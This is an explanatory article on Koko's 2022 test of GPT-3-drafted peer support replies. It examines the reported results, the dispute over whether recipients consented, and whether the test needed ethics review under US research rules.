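# Koko's 2022 test of GPT-3 in mental health peer support and the dispute over consent

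## What Koko tested and how it told the public

Koko is a nonprofit online service where people, many of them teenagers and young adults, send one another short, anonymous messages of emotional support. For a few days in October 2022, it let users draft replies to other people's posts with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that generates text by predicting how a passage will continue. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the test on Twitter on 6 January 2023. Critics soon accused Koko of experimenting on vulnerable people without their informed consent and without approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects research subjects by reviewing studies before they begin. Koko had no such approval, as Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reported. The headline is wrong about the model, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the test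 had ended.

### How a post got its reply

Koko grew out of Morris's doctoral work at the MIT Media Lab, according to Closegap, an organisation that supports students in schools and now works with Koko. The fullest account of the service is a paper by Koko's own team, *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018). It describes a system in which a chatbot carries every message. A user in difficulty (the recipient) writes up to 950 characters about a stressful situation and related negative thoughts. The chatbot passes the post to other users who have offered to help, and a helper replies in at most 600 characters. Posts and replies both averaged about 223 characters, or a few sentences. The two people never converse, but the recipient reads the reply and rates it good, ok or bad.

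Few Koko users, whether seeking or giving support, had much experience of life or counselling. In a 2017 survey of 496 users, the average age was 18. Koko gave new users a short tutorial, which at first taught them to reframe problems as in cognitive behavioural therapy. As its users became younger, Koko switched to a tutorial that stressed empathy and optimism, according to *Deep learning for language understanding of mental health concepts* (2018), a study of 500,000 Koko posts. Language models easily produce brief, warm encouragement, which may be part of why drafting replies by machine appealed to Koko.

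By the time of the dispute, the service was running on the chat platform Discord, where a reporter tried it for Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). The chatbot asked for a topic (dating, school, eating disorders and so on), a description of the problem and the "most negative thought" about it. While the reporter waited, it asked for help with other people's posts. For a post from someone who struggled to love themselves, it offered four openings, including "I've been there", and asked the reporter to choose one and add a few sentences. So a reply on Koko could be partly ready-made even without GPT-3, although Koko promised a connection with "real people who truly get you" in its Discord greeting.

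The October test gave helpers one more choice. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a screen that let the helper write a reply unaided or "With Koko". The second option produced a draft from a version of GPT-3 that Koko had fine-tuned (trained further on examples) to respond positively to posts about mental health. The helper could send the draft unchanged, edit it or discard it. Morris showed the process in a two-minute video. He opened a short post by someone having a hard time, and GPT-3 returned a draft within seconds, which he praised as "a really nice, articulate response".

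If the helper sent the draft, the recipient saw a note with it. Morris told Gizmodo the note read "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". In Fast Company Middle East's *People are using AI for therapy*, he remembered a notification that someone had replied, "cowritten by Koko bot". Both versions named the chatbot that recipients already dealt with when they used the service, without mentioning GPT-3.

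### The reported results

Morris published his results in a Twitter thread that began, "We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people". He wrote that Koko had used the model on "about 30,000 messages". He reported that recipients rated replies composed by AI and supervised by humans significantly higher than replies that humans wrote alone (p < .001), and that response times fell by 50%, "to well under a minute". He released no data, and the thread has no methods section, so people outside Koko have little more than these figures with which to evaluate the test.

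Even the number of AI-assisted messages is uncertain. Gizmodo took the 30,000 to be AI-assisted messages that helpers sent, or about 7.5 for each of the 4,000 recipients. That is a lot for a few days but possible, since one post can draw several replies. The archive that Morris and colleagues used in 2018 held nearly five replies per post. But according to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, Koko offered drafts on 30,000 posts, and helpers accepted about half of the offers. By that account, helpers would have sent about 15,000 assisted replies, fewer than four per recipient.

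The p value means that if the drafts made no difference to ratings, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries. It does not measure the size of the gap, and in a large sample even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. For example, if Koko had collected ratings on 30,000 assisted and 30,000 unassisted replies, and recipients had called about 60% of the unassisted ones good, a lead of about 1.3 percentage points for the assisted replies would have been enough for p < .001. Morris reported neither the share of good ratings in each group nor the size of the comparison group.

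That calculation also treats every rating as independent, which is doubtful because a person who rates one message generously tends to rate others generously too. With 7.5 ratings per person and a correlation of, say, 0.2 between ratings from the same person, the usual correction divides the sample by 1 + (7.5 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.3. The 30,000 ratings would then carry about as much information as 13,000 independent ones, and the smallest statistically significant gap would rise to about 2 points. It is unclear from the thread whether Koko made this correction, but a difference large enough to matter would probably still be significant after it.

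Self-selection is a more serious problem, because a larger sample would not fix it. Helpers chose when to press "With Koko", and Morris reported no random assignment. The comparison would understate the quality of the drafts if helpers tended to use GPT-3 for posts they didn't know how to answer, and overstate it if they tended to use it for routine posts that almost any kind reply would have satisfied. Helpers who liked the feature may also have differed from those who ignored it, and the ratings cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

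The fall in response time is easier to believe, since sending a finished draft is plainly quicker than composing a reply. But in well under a minute a helper had to read the post, read the draft and decide what to change, which left little time for rewriting. The psychologist John Grohol (2023), in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, noted that Morris never disclosed how many drafts helpers had edited significantly. Morris told Vice that he could recognise some replies as "largely unedited". We therefore don't know how much the helpers in the October test shaped the replies and how much they just approved the machine's output.

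A rating of good, ok or bad records whether someone liked a message when they read it. In 2018, Morris and colleagues wrote that they would need further measures to establish whether users found replies empathic in the usual research sense. The October figures offer no evidence on whether recipients felt better the next day or whether any draft did harm.

Koko had already run a tighter comparison in January 2018. Morris and colleagues randomly divided 1,284 new users into two groups and showed both groups replies written by human peers. The chatbot told one group that a peer had written the reply and told the other that the reply was its own. Of those who believed that a peer had replied, 60.6% rated the reply good, against 51.6% of those who believed that the bot had. Since humans had written every reply, the nine-point gap came from the attribution alone. In the October 2022 test, by contrast,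 replies that carried the bot's name scored higher. GPT-3's drafts may have been good enough to outweigh the penalty, "in collaboration with" may be a milder label than "I'm just a robot", or many recipients may have taken no notice of the label.

### The thread and the clarifications

After giving the figures, Morris wrote that Koko had "pulled this from our platform pretty quickly". He gave the reason: "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." That sentence caused most of the dispute that followed. Morris also wrote that empathy from a machine "feels weird, empty", and compared it to an e-card, which means less than a card somebody has gone out to buy and post, even if the words are identical.

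Readers took Morris to mean that Koko's users had received machine-written comfort without knowing it and found out afterwards. On Saturday 7 January, a day after the thread, he posted corrections, which Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* quoted. He wrote that Koko had not paired people up to chat with GPT-3 without their knowledge, and conceded that he could have worded his first tweet better. He said the feature was "opt-in" and that "everyone knew about the feature when it was live for a few days". The opt-in he described was for helpers, and recipients had no comparable button.

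Koko posted a longer statement, signed by Morris, on its blog the same weekend. Koko (2023) compared the drafts to the ready-made birthday greetings that social networks suggest, and maintained that whenever a helper used GPT-3, the recipient saw a notice that Koko Bot had helped. The statement included a picture of the notice. It also announced that Koko's clinical advisory board would meet to discuss guidelines for future work, including IRB approval.

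Morris gave interviews over the next days and weeks. He told Gizmodo that the uproar was a misunderstanding and that he should not have tried to discuss the matter on Twitter. He told Fast Company Middle East that he "misspoke". He also argued to Vice and Business Insider that a university study of the same kind would have counted as exempt research, and that Koko's test had been "just a product feature explored".

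### Who "people" were

On 9 January, James Felton (2023) reported a difficulty that many readers had already noticed, in *Controversial Experiment Saw Mental Health Support Provided Using AI*. If everyone knew about the feature while it was live, it is hard to see who learned of it later.

The natural reading is that recipients liked the replies until they learned how Koko had produced them, and that Koko withdrew the feature as a result. Several outlets printed this as fact. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* says users stopped giving high ratings once they learned that the messages were not entirely human-made, and *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* says they disliked the replies when told that a computer was counselling them. Both articles attribute the point to Morris and add no evidence of their own.

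Morris says that by "people" he meant himself and his team. He told Gizmodo that recipients had known about the AI from the start, from the line on each message and an explanation when they joined. The change he described was in his own response. He told Vice that the flavour of the drafts becomes noticeable over time, "(at least to me)", and that you start to see which replies the helper had barely edited. He told Fast Company Middle East that he had been using and playing with the tool for a year, and that its replies seemed right to him but did not make him feel supported.

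Some evidence supports this version. The thread gives no ratings from after people learned of the machine's role, though these would have been the test's most striking result if Koko had observed them. The reflections that follow the disputed sentence were also not new in January 2023. Morris and colleagues had written in 2018 that machines lack lived human experience, that the effort behind a supportive message may matter as much as its content, and that a robot might begin as a solution and end as "a usurper", in the sociologist Sherry Turkle's phrase. The thread repeats all three points, in places almost word for word. The passage therefore looks more like a long-held opinion, partly supported by the 2018 experiment, than a finding from October.

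But the explanation fits the sentence badly. Morris and his team built the feature, so they cannot have *learned* that a machine was helping to write the messages. At most they grew tired of its style, which is a different claim from the one in the thread. Later reports named different groups. NowThis' *When AI Meets Mental Health ... Where is the Line?* (2023) reported that Morris had been referring to the peer supporters, but they had pressed a button to get the draft, so they knew about the machine too. Later in 2023, Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* reported that Koko's leaders had found that users could often tell when a reply came from a bot, and disliked such replies once they knew. The same article included Morris's assurance that the app had contained a note about AI. Both can be true if recipients missed the note or did not understand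 it, and later recognised the style themselves. That would be close to the natural reading of Morris's sentence.

Nobody disputes that GPT-3's replies passed through a human helper before reaching the recipient, or that Koko dropped the feature within days despite the better ratings. It is also fairly certain that the notice existed, although the evidence for it comes only from Koko. Morris described it in much the same terms to every outlet, and Popular Science, which reported that Koko had not informed recipients, produced no unlabelled reply. None of these reports quotes any of the 4,000 people who received the replies, so it is not known whether they understood the notice or whether any of them felt deceived afterwards.

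## Did the recipients consent?

Even if every assisted reply carried the notice Morris described, recipients may not have consented. Informed consent requires that a person receive the relevant information, understand it, be free to refuse, and then agree. According to Grohol, the minimum information users need is roughly what an experiment is about, and how and when the experimenter will use their data.

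Koko's defence relied on three things that resemble consent. The first is notice, telling people that something is happening without asking them to agree to it. The second is opting in, which is a real choice but covers only the person who makes it. The third is acceptance of the terms of service, which people give when they join, often long before the company thinks of what it later wants to try.

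Morris told Vice that everyone "has to provide consent when using the service". The user agreement that Morris and colleagues quoted in 2018 allowed Koko to share usage data "in connection with research, analytics, or similar purposes", in aggregate form. That covers studying records of what users do, but it is hard to read as permission to change who writes the replies they get and see how they react. Koko may have rewritten the agreement by 2022, but Morris quoted no clause about machine-written replies in his answers to Vice.

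### What helpers and recipients agreed to

The case for consent is fairly strong for the helpers. They chose to use GPT-3 and could freely discard its draft. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* reports that they turned the offer down about half the time, which suggests that they felt free to refuse. It is less clear what they knew about the risks. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked Vice who would be accountable if the AI made a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was shifting that burden onto the community members who chose to use it. An 18-year-old helper with a few minutes' training could be the last check on GPT-3's text, which can sound plausible even when it is unsound. It is not known whether Koko told helpers this, or that it would compare their ratings.

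Each part of consent is weaker for recipients. The notice Morris described did not mention a trial or any risk. Since Koko Bot carried every message, a recipient could easily take "in collaboration with Koko Bot" to mean that the bot had passed the reply along.

Morris told Gizmodo that Koko had explained the matter "during the on-boarding process". But the feature ran for only a few days, so most users would have joined before it existed. They could have learned of it that way only if Koko repeated the explanation in October or had always told newcomers that the bot might write replies. Morris was less specific with Vice, saying that users "correspond with our bot all the time" and had met "this concept" on joining. Users could have known that a bot delivered messages without knowing that it had started writing them.

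Recipients had little freedom to refuse. Morris said they could decide whether to read the message. If the notice came in the alert, as his account to Fast Company Middle East suggests, a recipient could leave the reply unopened. If it came with the text, they might have read the reply before they noticed it. In either case, they could not ask the helper to write unaided, so refusing meant going without that person's reply. Refusing also would not have kept their post from GPT-3, which had already processed it to produce the draft. When a helper requested a draft and then discarded it, the recipient presumably saw no label, because a human had written the reply that arrived.

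No account of the test describes Koko asking recipients to agree to it. At best, they received vague and late notice.

### The critics' argument and Morris's replies

No single critic set out the whole case, but their objections fit together as an argument:

1. Recipients were subjects of the October test.
2. Whether a machine had written a reply was information that mattered to them.
3. A label that arrives with a reply does not amount to agreement.
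4. A service owes people in distress more care than it owes ordinary customers.

If all of this is true, Koko should have asked recipients before it let GPT-3 draft replies to them.

Morris responded to the claim that recipients were subjects by saying that Koko had offered the tool to helpers, to see whether it made them more effective, and that nobody was chatting with the AI directly. A human sent every message, which was a real safeguard because a helper could stop a bad draft. But recipients were still part of the test because Koko judged GPT-3 by their ratings, just as pupils are part of a trial when a school gives some teachers a new textbook and judges it by the pupils' marks.

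Having a human send the replies also made disclosure more important. Edwards, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, observed that people who use AI for therapy typically know they are not talking to a real human. Koko's recipients, however, had come to a service that promised them real people, and a real person did send the reply, so they had little reason to suspect that the sender hadn't written it.

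Morris maintained that everyone knew what the label meant. Grohol called the wording cryptic and said an objective researcher would have no way to confirm that everyone had understood it. He also argued that recipients had no real way to opt out. Caitlin Seeley of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Popular Science that people should know whether a human or a computer created what they are reading. A plainer label would have met Seeley's demand but not Grohol's, because he wanted Koko to ask recipients for their consent.

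Morris also told Vice that there had been "no deception". Luke Stark, who studies information and media at Western University in Ontario, disagreed, telling Vice that it is unethical to deceive research participants without good reason. If the notice appeared as Morris says, "deception" is probably too strong, because Koko would have told recipients something true, though in words that many of them could misread. The wording may still have left them with a false belief, so the missing evidence about what they understood is important.

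The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who founded the medical ethics division at NYU's medical school, was more careful than some of the coverage. He thought it "somewhat murky" whether Koko had acted without its users' consent or knowledge, and said that if it had, the test was "highly unethical". In any case, he held that people with mental health problems need clear consent, privacy protection, independent review and a warning that the technology is experimental, which is far more than a line crediting Koko Bot provides.

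The point about distress got the least direct reply. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone who uses technology outside the standard of care should "overly disclose" it, because people who seek mental health support are vulnerable. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) reported, citing Koko's website, that more than two million people had used its support services, most of them adolescents. Researchers who study minors normally seek a parent's permission as well as the young person's agreement. Koko could hardly have asked parents, since by Morris's account it collected no email addresses, phone numbers or usernames.

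Morris said that the test "imposed no further risk". He may be right, since recipients would otherwise have received a reply from a lightly trained stranger, and a GPT-3 draft checked by a stranger need not be worse. But he published no measure of harm, and low risk would not settle the question of consent, because people can reasonably want a say in who comforts them even when every option is safe.

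A better defence would be that a long consent form might well drive away people in distress, such as a teenager who has just described their worst thought. But Koko's chatbot already asked anyone who posted several questions, and it could have added one about whether an AI might help write the replies. Koko seems to have offered something like this at some point. Agarwal (2024), in *More people are turning to mental health AI chatbots*, reported that when Koko gave its users the option of involving AI, most preferred "a strictly human experience" and opted out. It is unclear whether those users were helpers or recipients, or when Koko asked them. If they were recipients, this is the best available evidence that asking would have changed what many of them received.

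Koko also had an earlier warning about consent. In January 2017, according to Grohol, Morris and his team released the bot on two Reddit forums without telling users or letting them opt in to having their words analysed. Users were angry, and the bot did not last long there.

### Does it matter who wrote the reply?

Almost five years earlier, Koko had tested the claim that authorship mattered to recipients. In the January 2018 experiment, the share of users who rated peers' replies good fell by nine percentage points when Morris and colleagues credited the replies to a robot. They compared 842 ratings under the peer label with 440 under the robot label.

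The abstract gives the P value as .02, while the body of the paper gives it as below .01. The abstract's figure is probably a slip, because the test statistic reported in the body works out at P = .0099. Either way, chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is less certain. With samples like these, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15 percentage points.

This experiment weakens Koko's position in the dispute over consent in two ways. It gave Morris's team evidence from their own users that some people value the same words less when they believe a machine wrote them. Its notice was also much clearer than the one in October 2022, because nobody could take "I'm just a robot" to mean that the bot was only delivering the message.

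The experiment had its own consent problem because it relied on misleading people. Koko told users in the robot group that software had produced a comforting message that another user had actually written. The team had done much the same in 2016, when its chatbot answered new posts with old replies by other users and presented them as its own ideas. Researchers sometimes need to mislead participants to isolate the effect of a belief, but they usually explain the deception afterwards. The paper does not mention Koko giving users such an explanation.

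It also has limits as evidence about GPT-3. The robot's apologetic tone ("I'm still learning") may have lowered the ratings, and the team could not check whether users believed the claim. Most importantly, it compared a person with a machine, whereas recipients in October got messages from people assisted by a machine. The closest later evidence on assisted messages is in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), an experiment in which people judged the sender of a short message, with or without a label disclosing AI assistance. The label reduced the warmth they saw in the sender of a thank-you message from 5.59 to 4.76, but made no significant difference when the message was a boast or an accusation. Each comparison had only about 70 people, but the pattern makes sense, because people value a thank-you note or a message of support partly for the effort someone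 put into writing it.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), participants rated relationship advice written by humans and by GPT-4, under labels that were sometimes false. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect. In the second, with 500, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 on a five-point scale, and ratings of emotional empathy (whether the author seemed to share the reader's feelings) from 3.41 to 3.08. The advice GPT-4 had actually written still scored about 0.6 points higher for quality than the human advice, which more than offset the label's effect.

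In the second experiment, Festor and colleagues excluded 103 of the 616 people who started because they failed a check on what they had been told about the task. These participants were paid, were in no particular distress, and saw the label on every page. Koko's recipients were seeking mental health support and had only a one-line notice, so some may have missed or misunderstood it.

The participants in that study judged advice for an imagined break-up, so the results may reveal little about people who need comfort. Studies in which people describe their own troubles are more relevant, but their results conflict. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, a 2025 article, summarises one in which participants felt less heard when they believed that an AI had answered them. But when the researchers labelled every reply truthfully, AI and human replies left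 people feeling equally heard. According to Festor and colleagues, Rubin and colleagues (2025) also found that an AI label reduced the empathy people perceived. Rubin's participants were willing to wait significantly longer for a human reply when they could have had an AI's immediately. Koko had counted its faster replies as a benefit, but some recipients might have preferred to wait.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) is the most useful paper for the question of consent because its four studies let participants choose between truthfully labelled human and AI replies. Participants picked human replies more often but rated the AI replies they picked higher. In the first study, 61% chose the human source most of the time, 25% chose the AI most of the time, and the rest split their choices evenly. Koko therefore could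 not infer from high ratings that its recipients would have agreed to GPT-3's help, because people may turn down in advance something they would have liked. Nor could it assume that they would all have refused, so the only way to respect their preferences was to ask each person.

Together, these experiments support the critics on consent. Information is relevant to a decision if many people would choose differently with it, even if knowing it wouldn't spoil the experience. The experiments don't show that a truthful label ruins a supportive message, and Morris's claim that "it didn't work" once people knew goes further than most of the results justify.

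### A one-word edit

Suppose someone writes to Koko that they froze during a class presentation and can't face going back. GPT-3 drafts the reply "That sounds really embarrassing, and I know how that feels." One helper sends the draft unchanged. Another changes "embarrassing" to "frightening" before sending it, because the post described panic. Does the second helper owe the recipient the same disclosure as the first?

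The second helper's edit shows that they read the post and noticed what the draft had missed, and this attention is much of what a recipient hopes for from a peer. But the first helper may have read just as closely and found nothing to correct, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of care. The recipient also doesn't see the draft or the edit.

Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PeerPen*, offer a better place to draw the line. They built a tool that could either draft a supportive reply or revise one the user had written, and interviewed 15 people who tried it on real posts from online mental health communities. Whether a reply felt like the participants' own depended less on how much of the text was machine-written than on whether they had supplied the intention behind it and controlled the changes. One participant felt they were mostly editing the AI's work, and suggested writing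 first and then letting the tool clean up. By that test, both of Koko's helpers are on the same side of the line, because the content of their replies came from GPT-3. A helper who wrote a reply and accepted one suggested word would be on the other side, and would owe the recipient little more than someone who uses a spellchecker.

Some of these participants also imagined receiving such replies. One called an AI-written comment "a violation of trust". Another feared that a person in crisis who discovered the AI's role would feel that nobody could be bothered to write to them. Several worried that once people knew such a tool existed, they would start to doubt replies that humans had written alone. This last worry is a reason to label every reply that began as a machine's draft, however much the helper changed. If lightly edited drafts lost the label, recipients could not tell whether an unlabeled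 reply was written by a human alone.

Both helpers' replies need the same notice, and Koko should provide it because it built the tool and ran the test. "An AI drafted this reply, and another user checked it and chose to send it" would be accurate in both cases. "In collaboration with Koko Bot" overstates the role of a helper who only pressed send. Neither wording would replace asking recipients beforehand whether they wanted such replies.

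Even if the message is labeled, the helper still has a duty not to send a false personal claim. The draft includes the words "I know how that feels", but GPT-3 does not know. A helper who has never frozen in front of a class would be telling the recipient something untrue by sending that line, and could fix it by changing "know" to "imagine". Morris and colleagues ran into this problem in 2018, when their chatbot reused lines such as "I've also struggled with an eating disorder". They acknowledged that it should not have reused some of these personal accounts.

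## Was it research that needed ethics review?

Many critics objected that no IRB had reviewed the October test before Koko ran it. Whether the test should have been reviewed depends on whether it met the US regulatory definition of human subjects research and whether any law required a private nonprofit to submit such research for review. The test may well have met the definition, but federal law probably did not require Koko to have it reviewed.

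### Research or product test?

The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with human subjects, defines research as a "systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Definitions for purposes of this policy*, 2020). It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains and analyses information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. Interaction includes ordinary communication, and intervention includes manipulating someone's environment for research. These definitions applied in October 2022, and a later update in the Federal Register (2024) made no substantive amendments.

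If the test was research, the recipients were human subjects, because Koko's chatbot communicated with them and Morris's team analysed their ratings.

It is harder to say whether the test was research at all. Companies routinely try two versions of a feature on their users to see which works better, and the method alone doesn't distinguish such a product test from a scientific experiment. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied people in a mental health crisis with Koko's existing randomisation tool, which was mainly used to test features such as the app's colour palette. The Common Rule distinguishes the two by what the investigator set out to learn. The same button and ratings could therefore be part of a product test, if Koko only wanted to know whether to keep the "With Koko" button,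 or of research, if it wanted to know how people respond to comfort written by a machine.

Morris called the test a product feature, and its informality supports that description. Koko ran it for a few days without random assignment, and he said he had no official data to share. But he also compared two groups of replies, reported a significance test and drew a conclusion about simulated empathy in general. He later told Vice that he had written about the test to temper enthusiasm for GPT-3 as a replacement for therapists, which is a lesson for the whole field. However, he said this after the test, and whether it counted as research depends on what Koko designed it to find out. An IRB could reasonably have decided either way.

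### Whom the rules bind

Even clear-cut research can fall outside the Common Rule. The rule covers research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Morris said Koko had received no federal funding, NBC News reported in *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). If so, and if no federal agency regulated the test in some other way, the Common Rule did not apply.

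Some early coverage misstated the law. Edwards first wrote in Ars Technica that research on people without legally effective consent was illegal in the US unless an IRB waived the requirement. He later corrected this, saying that the regulation he had cited applies only to federal research projects. That is slightly too narrow, since the regulation also binds universities and companies that do research with federal support. The Australian edition of Gizmodo carried a similar claim, that experiments without informed consent were illegal in academic or medical contexts. Gizmodo later corrected it, noting that IRBs sometimes grant exceptions to the consent rules.

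The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules on consent and IRB review for clinical investigations of the products it regulates, regardless of who funds the research. Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to treat or diagnose a disease. Koko described its helpers as "not therapists, not counselors", so it could argue that a tool for drafting their messages was not a medical device. But Morris also described the service as mental health support, and it is unsettled how the FDA would have classified the tool.

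State law may go further than the Common Rule, which leaves in force any state law that gives subjects additional protection. Koko is based in San Francisco, and California's statute on consent to medical experiments mainly covers physical procedures, drugs, devices and the withholding of treatment. It probably doesn't cover a supportive text message unless the software counts as a device. Maryland's law is broader and requires anyone who conducts research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, even without federal funding.

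Maryland has just under 2% of the US population. If half of the 4,000 recipients were Americans spread evenly across the population, a few dozen of them lived there. It is unsettled whether that would bring a Californian service with anonymous users under Maryland's law. The October test would also have to count as research, so the definition of research could decide whether Koko broke the law in Maryland.

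Alex John London, who directs the Center for Ethics and Policy at Carnegie Mellon University, said that people are often shocked to learn how little US law governs research with humans. He argued that an organisation should seek IRB review even when it doesn't have to, because review reduces risk. He also wanted to know how Koko had made sure that the people in the test "were not the most vulnerable users in acute psychological crisis".

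Morris responded in *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* that Koko always directed users at higher risk to crisis lines and closely monitored the responses while the feature was live. That doesn't fully answer London. Jaroszewski and colleagues reported that Koko's crisis-detection software had a sensitivity of 0.64 in 2017, meaning that it missed more than a third of the posts that trained coders judged to show a possible crisis. Koko may have improved it by 2022. But directing users to a crisis line doesn't necessarily keep them out of a test. In the 2017 trial, people in the control group saw a list of crisis services and then went on using Koko as usual. An IRB would probably have asked about this before the October test began.

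### Would a university study have been exempt?

Morris claimed that the test would have been exempt if a university had run it. The Common Rule exempts certain low-risk categories of research on human subjects from most of its requirements. He gave five reasons: Koko did not plan to publish, it collected no identifying data, it added no risk, it deceived nobody, and every user had consented by accepting the terms of service.

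The category that best fits the test is "benign behavioral interventions". The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives examples such as playing an online game or solving puzzles in a noisy room. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. The subjects must be adults who agree in advance to both the intervention and the data collection.

The age limit alone probably excludes the October test from this category, which researchers cannot use for studies of children. Most of Koko's users were adolescents, according to its website. Koko could have limited the test to adults, but Morris never mentioned such a limit.

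In 2017, a federal advisory committee on research protections approved recommendations on how to apply the exemption (HHS, 2017). The committee thought that the advance agreement the exemption requires had to be "meaningful" but did not have to amount to explicit consent. People who know that researchers will collect data while they do a computer task, and who do it anyway, may count as having agreed. But they must know that they are taking part in research. For example, a study that changes the timing of a pedestrian signal and films how people cross the street would not be exempt unless the pedestrians had agreed beforehand.

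Koko's recipients were more like the pedestrians. They had accepted terms that let Koko use their data for research, but nobody had told them about this intervention before they received it. For the adults, one sentence from the chatbot before they posted might have been enough notice.

Morris's point about identifying data has some merit, since recording answers anonymously is one of three ways to meet the exemption's privacy condition. But a study must also meet the other conditions, and anonymity made the age limit harder to satisfy, because a service that knows almost nothing about its users can't easily show that they are adults. Anonymous people can also still be human subjects if the researcher intervenes or interacts with them.

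The claim that the test added no risk is plausible but unproven. Leslie Wolf, a law professor at Georgia State University, pointed out that people in mental pain could feel worse if the AI produced careless or biased text that nobody reviewed. The advisory committee wanted researchers to consider who the subjects are when judging whether an intervention might offend or embarrass them. Its example of a study that would not qualify was a simulated dating app that rejects every student who takes part. A kind message is far milder than such a rejection, though someone who has just confided in a stranger could be hurt to learn that a machine had drafted the reply.

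Avoiding deception would not have made the test exempt either, because the test would still have had to meet this category's other requirements. Deceiving subjects about the nature or purpose of a study disqualifies it from the category unless they agreed in advance to be misled.

Morris's argument on Twitter was about publication, which has nothing to do with the conditions of this exemption but could affect whether the test counted as research at all. HHS guidance on quality improvement, meaning an organisation's efforts to make its own service better, calls the intent to publish "an insufficient criterion" for research, since people also publish accounts of things that aren't research. The same guidance, quoted in the University of Illinois' *Does publication make it research?*, says a project may involve research even if nobody intends to publish it. Morris had no plans for a journal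 article, but he did announce the results in a thread that got more than eight million views.

Koko's test fits the other exempt categories poorly. One covers surveys, interviews and the observation of public behaviour, but not studies that also change what happens to people. Another covers the analysis of existing data, if the researcher records it anonymously and never contacts the subjects. An outside academic who received the ratings from Koko after the test might have qualified under this category, but Koko could not, because it had arranged the replies that people rated.

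A university team would therefore probably have had to submit the October test to its IRB. The board might have used expedited review, a quicker procedure for certain research that poses no more than minimal risk.

### How universities handled Koko's earlier studies

Morris also told Vice that earlier research by Koko, "along these lines, but with more complexity", had been exempt, but he did not name the research. Three studies of Koko's users that he co-wrote or his company took part in show how such work could go ahead without an IRB approving the experiment itself.

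The largest was the 2017 trial with Harvard. Jaroszewski and colleagues report that Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the service when they first opened it. The versions differed only for the 1,580 people whose posts Koko later flagged as signs of a possible crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. Koko also asked those in the treatment group how likely they were to use the list, and showed the reluctant ones short messages about common fears, such as that calling a helpline would bring the police. Among the 652 people who answered a follow-up survey, 48.9% of the treatment group had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group.

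Harvard's IRB approved the "analysis of these preexisting, anonymous data", which covers what the researchers did with the records but does not mention the random assignment or consent. Users agreed by accepting Koko's terms, which allowed it to share their posts with third parties for research. Yet the paper calls the study a formal test of the intervention and states a hypothesis, so the study looks much more like research than the October test does.

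Jaroszewski and colleagues wrote that it was still an open question how far users should know that an app might experiment on them, and whether experiments in health apps should have to offer more benefit for the same risk because the users may be vulnerable. Morris was one of the three authors, so he had raised these questions in print three years before the October test.

*Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, 2022) reported on three self-help courses of five to eight minutes each. Tumblr users who searched for any of more than 1,300 terms related to mental health got a message from Koko's chatbot, which could lead them to a course. One course was for teenagers who harmed themselves, and its analysis included only users aged 13 to 19. After consulting Stony Brook University's IRB, the researchers classed the work as "nonhuman subjects research" because all the data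 came from an anonymous programme evaluation.

Anonymity alone does not take a study outside the federal definition of human subjects research. Koko's chatbot had contacted these teenagers, given them an exercise designed to change how they felt about themselves, and measured the result. The classification makes more sense if the university's own researchers did none of those things, which was the reason Stony Brook gave for the next study's classification.

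*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reported a trial without GPT-3 that Koko had run in August and September 2022, just before the October test. Koko randomly gave 374 people aged 18 to 25 who had shown signs of being at risk either a crisis hotline number or a one-minute scripted exercise. The exercise asked about triggers, ways of coping and people to call, and ended with a safety plan and hotline information. Ten minutes later, people who had done the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness. They were also more than twice as likely to report using the resources they had received.

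Jessica Schleider, a psychologist at Stony Brook and a co-author, explained the IRB's decision by saying that Koko's staff had designed the study, recruited the participants and collected the data as part of an internal evaluation. Her lab had only analysed the data, after Koko had removed anything that identified people. The decision fits the wording of the rule, under which a person is a human subject only if the investigator interacts with them or obtains identifiable information about them. Koko did interact with them but was not bound by the rule, so an experiment on people at risk of harming themselves could proceed without any IRB having to judge whether it was safe.

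Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at NYU, called the trial "completely, horribly unethical" because it tried an unproven intervention on people who might be suicidal. That is harsh, given that the control group got what platforms usually offer and the exercise ended with hotline information. But someone who quit the exercise halfway might not have seen that information, and an IRB could have asked Koko to show it first, as the 2017 trial did.

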